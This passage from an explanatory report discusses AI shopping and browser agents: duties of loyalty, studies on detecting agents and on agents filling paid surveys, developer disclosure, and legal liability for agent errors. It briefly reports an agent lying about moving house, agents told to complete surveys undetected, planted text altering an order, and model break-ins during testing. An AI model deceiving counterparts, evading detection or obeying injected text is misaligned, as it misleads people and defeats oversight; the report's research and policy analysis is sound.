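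Companies could object that commissions and advertising pay for free agents. If the duty reduced that income, they might charge more or give free users weaker models, and Project Deal suggests that a weaker model can also cost users money. But a free agent can cost more than a paid one. The user who loses $312 a year would do better to pay $20 a month, or $240 a year, for an agent without the 3% loss. Someone who spent only $2,000 a year through the agent would lose about $60 and be better off with the free one. The proposal wouldn't ban commissions, so companies could still offer both kinds of agent, but users would know that the free one was funded in other ways.

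A duty of loyalty also doesn't guarantee a good deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) bases its test of bargaining agents on the law that governs human agents. It counts an agent as loyal if the agent never accepts terms worse than its user's limit. If the owner of the folding bike had set a minimum of $30, an agent that sold it for $38 would pass, even though it got $27 less than Opus did. The test separately measures how good a deal the agent gets.

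An agent's loyalty to its user would not protect the person on the other side of the sale. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog explained its late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. That lie was harmless, but a seller's agent could just as easily invent a rival buyer and get its user a better price.

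## Telling agents from people, and who answers for what they do

In Project Deal, everyone knew agents were doing the bargaining. On the open web, a shop or forum usually has to work out for itself whether a visitor is a person or a browser agent. It may also need to find out who is responsible if the visit goes wrong.

### How browser agents give themselves away

Browser agents use ordinary browsers, often on their users' own computers, so a website can't easily pick them out by their software or internet address. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) looked for other signs by sending seven agents to a website they had built: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to book a flight, shop or write in a forum. For comparison, 56 students did the same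 tasks on their own computers.

The website recorded details that each browser exposed, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, as well as how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits, then used it to sort the rest into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people.

Mouse movement was one of the clearest signs of an agent, and typing also helped. The students moved the pointer across the screen, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the thing it clicked. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT agent pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in a box without pressing any keys. The other three agents pressed keys, but much faster and more evenly than people do. ChatGPT agent sometimes identified its system as a Mac while pasting with the Windows shortcut.

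The table shows the classifier's F1 score, which would be 1 if it sorted every visit correctly.

| What the classifier used | Tasks it had trained on | A task it hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93–0.97 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to a real shop, whose pages will differ from the test site's. Even there, the scores for classifiers that used browser details may be too high. The students brought their own computers, while the agents ran on a few test machines or on their makers' servers, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the machines. In real use, Comet runs on the same laptop its owner shops with. The classifier also can't identify an agent it wasn't trained on, and an agent's maker could add humanlike mouse movements.

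A detector that makes few mistakes can still flag many people as agents. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 visitors are agents, and a detector catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 99 people along with the 100 agents. These mistakes would probably affect some groups more than others. Customers who can't use a mouse may navigate entirely by keyboard, and those with password managers may fill in boxes without typing, so both could look like agents. A study of students doing three tasks can't show how often that would happen.

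Wang and colleagues also tested the free tools that Cloudflare, a web security company, offers for blocking AI visitors. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. If websites block only agents that identify themselves, the makers of other agents have a good reason to keep theirs unidentified.

### Agents that fill in surveys

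Survey researchers have an especially strong reason to keep agents out, because they pay for people's opinions. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested the browser agents of Google, Anthropic and Perplexity in February 2026 on a survey about drones and privacy. They gave each agent 30 attempts at each of three versions of the survey, with instructions such as "Fill out the survey for me".

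| Agent | Ordinary survey | Survey that asked people not to use AI | Survey that blocked pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 of 30 completed | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Perplexity | 21 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Gemini refused every time, because the consent form showed that the researchers wanted answers from real people. Perplexity has a zero in the last column because its agent entered text by pasting and got stuck.

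A plain request not to use AI stopped Claude every time and Perplexity most of the time. Xu and Malkin also got fewer completions when they told the agents to complete the ordinary survey "naturally without being detected". Claude finished three of ten attempts and Perplexity two. The wording seems to have alerted the models that the researchers wanted genuine answers.

The survey also asked whether AI had helped to fill it in. The agents answered yes in 61 of their 63 surveys, although two of those answers wrongly named ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, all 150 human participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, said they hadn't used AI, but their copying and pasting suggested that about five had. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, about 84% of those who took the ordinary survey appeared to have used AI.

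So asking is easy and surprisingly effective, but it may stop working because a user who wants the $1.25 payment can tell the agent to answer "no". Xu and Malkin didn't test that instruction. They found no sign that any of their paid participants had used a browser agent, so the results show how agents behave in a trial, but not how people will use them to earn money.

### What honest identification would offer

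Websites wouldn't need to study anyone's typing if agents identified themselves. An agent can state its name in each request, but any program can copy or omit a name. OpenAI identifies ChatGPT agent more reliably by signing its requests with a secret key, without which nobody can produce a valid signature. A website can check the signature with a matching key that OpenAI publishes.

A shop that recognised an agent could let it browse but ask the customer to confirm an unusually large order. A forum could label the agent's posts, and people running a survey could exclude it. They would all know which company to contact about a fault.

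The signature identifies the software but not the user or what the user has authorised. Some organisations that responded to a consultation by the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, supported "Know Your Agent" checks that would also verify an agent's purpose and permissions. A shop could then refuse an order for 100 items from an agent with permission to buy ten. But the shop would also learn more about its customers, who can currently buy most things without explaining their plans.

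The main objection to having agents identify themselves is that websites would use this to block software their users have chosen. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant", so a website's rules for automated crawlers shouldn't apply to it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity did not decide whether a store may refuse a customer's agent, so an agent that identifies itself could still be blocked.

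The objection is strongest against a dominant shop that has its own shopping agent, and much weaker against a survey, which is worthless if agents answer it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the DRCF's members, can designate companies with entrenched market power and impose remedies on them, including for terms that exclude competitors. It could in principle make a dominant shop admit agents that identify themselves, while leaving survey researchers free to refuse them. Neither shops nor researchers can choose whether to admit agents that hide what they are.

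### What developers disclose

Few developers did much in 2025 to help websites tell agents from people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of that year.

| What the Index found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside safety tests | 23 |
| A detailed safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
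| No documented practice of telling people they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| A browser name that resembles ordinary Chrome | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 |

The researchers relied on public information and letters to the companies, and didn't test the agents themselves. A company may therefore have run safety tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

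Many of these agents run on models whose makers do publish safety reports. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, who led the work, argues that these reports aren't enough, because an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect how safely it behaves (Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026)). The browser tests described earlier support his argument: the same model resisted far more attacks in one harness than in another.

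The Index also rated autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent as a whole, according to the AI Agent Index website. Developers were more willing to publish scores on tests of ability, with nine of the 30 doing so.

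Comet was among the most autonomous agents, yet its developer disclosed very little about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes Comet as working on its own once it had a request, with no easy way for the user to step in, whereas ChatGPT agent asked for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout. The researchers also found no description of a sandbox to contain Comet's mistakes, in addition to the missing safety tests mentioned earlier.

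The Index's website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and there seems to be no newer one. The figures predate Muse and Dots. They also exclude the prompt injection results Anthropic published during 2026, so they may make Anthropic's current disclosure look worse than it is.

### An order for 100 mugs

Suppose Maya asks her agent to order ten mugs at $8 each. The agent orders 100, and the shop charges her $800 instead of $80.

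In the United States, Maya probably can't escape the contract just because she never saw the order. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Maine's version, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A federal law also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. Maya gave her agent the job of buying mugs, so a court would probably attribute the order to her.

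The result would be much the same if Maya had sent a human assistant. The shop could usually hold her to the order if it reasonably believed the assistant had her authority. But she could claim the extra cost from the assistant, who had ignored her instructions. She can't sue her AI agent, so she has to recover her loss from the company that made it or bear the loss herself.

The model law's section on errors may not help Maya. It lets people undo a mistake they make while dealing with someone else's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. It isn't clear that a mistake by Maya's agent counts as her own. Most online shops also show the quantity and total before taking payment, which is a chance to correct the order even if only the agent sees it.

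Ordinary contract law might release Maya if the shop knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake. An order for 10,000 mugs to a small flat would look suspicious, but 100 mugs could be for a café.

Maya's best hope may be to return 90 of the mugs. Shoppers in the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days for any reason, unless the shop custom-made the goods, for example by printing names on the mugs. US law gives online shoppers no such general right, so there she would depend on the shop's returns policy.

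If she can't return them, a lot depends on what caused the mistake.

| Why 100 mugs arrived | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| Maya typed 100 by accident | Maya |
| Her agent misread the request | Maya at first, with a possible claim against the agent's maker |
| A stranger's planted text changed the quantity | Maya at first, unless she can find the attacker or blame the agent's maker |
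| The shop hid the fact that it sold mugs in packs of ten | The shop |
| The shop's own agent recorded 10 as 100 | The shop |

### When the shop's agent is at fault

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that UK businesses are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

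A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrote that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which Air Canada's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

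The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. It also involved a person who read the chatbot's answer and relied on it. If the shop's chatbot had wrongly told Maya's agent that the mugs came singly, a court would have to decide whether an agent can rely on a statement on its user's behalf. It would be strange if the shop escaped responsibility because Maya had used software to ask.

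### When the user's agent is at fault

If Maya's own agent misread "ten", she might have a claim against its maker. Companies try to limit such claims in their terms, and Anthropic tells people who use Claude in Chrome that they remain responsible for its actions. But the DRCF points out in its 2026 paper that UK consumers have a right to digital products and services that meet minimum standards of quality, and to fair contract terms. A customer could argue that an agent that turns ten into 100 doesn't meet those standards, and that a term making her pay for every error is unfair.

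That argument seems to be untested in court. The regulators add that the result depends on the contract and on what the company supplies, and that their paper isn't a statement of policy. They say more firmly that when a company uses agents in its own business, the agents' autonomy doesn't reduce the company's duty to obey the law.

Maya would also have to prove what happened. Records of her request, the shop's page and the agent's actions would show whether she typed the wrong number, the agent misread it or the page was misleading. The DRCF recommends that companies keep such records. Only ten of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave users a detailed trace of their actions. The DRCF also warns that when several agents deal with each other, an error can spread between them and leave the customer unsure which company to contact. If one agent had chosen the mugs, another had filled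 the basket and a third had paid, Maya might need records from three companies.

Product liability is a poor fit for the mugs because it mainly covers injury and damaged property, and Maya has only lost money. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Where product liability does apply, a claim may be simpler, because the maker of a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful. It also protects bystanders who never bought the product.

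The European Union has settled that last question in a new directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers injury, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. An agent's maker could therefore be liable if a defect wiped a family's photographs, but a company like PocketOS couldn't use the directive to claim for its lost bookings. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so someone harmed by a volunteer's agent may have to claim under another law.

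Two official inquiries in late 2026 instead concern what Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models did in incidents such as break-ins during testing. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Its chairman has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their security tests, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The European Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December but had so far only asked for information, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

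### When the injured person is a stranger

The shop in the mug case at least knows who Maya is, because it has her address and payment. If her bank cancels the payment, the shop can ask for the mugs back or claim the price from her.

Someone who has no dealings with the user, such as a person whom an agent defames or whose files it deletes, is in a weaker position because they can't rely on a contract or a returns policy. They would normally have to show that the user or the maker was careless or broke some other duty. A user who gives an agent vague instructions and never checks on it looks careless, but the injured person has to find them first. Scott Shambaugh could tell at once that MJ Rathbun was an agent, but the person who ran it has remained anonymous.

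Signed requests would help if the agent's maker kept a record of which user was behind each visit and a court could order the maker to reveal it. Websites wouldn't need to know every visitor's name, so most users would keep their privacy. But this would work only for agents that run through a company's service. Someone who installs an open-source agent on a rented computer can leave out the signature, and there may be no company with a record of who they are.
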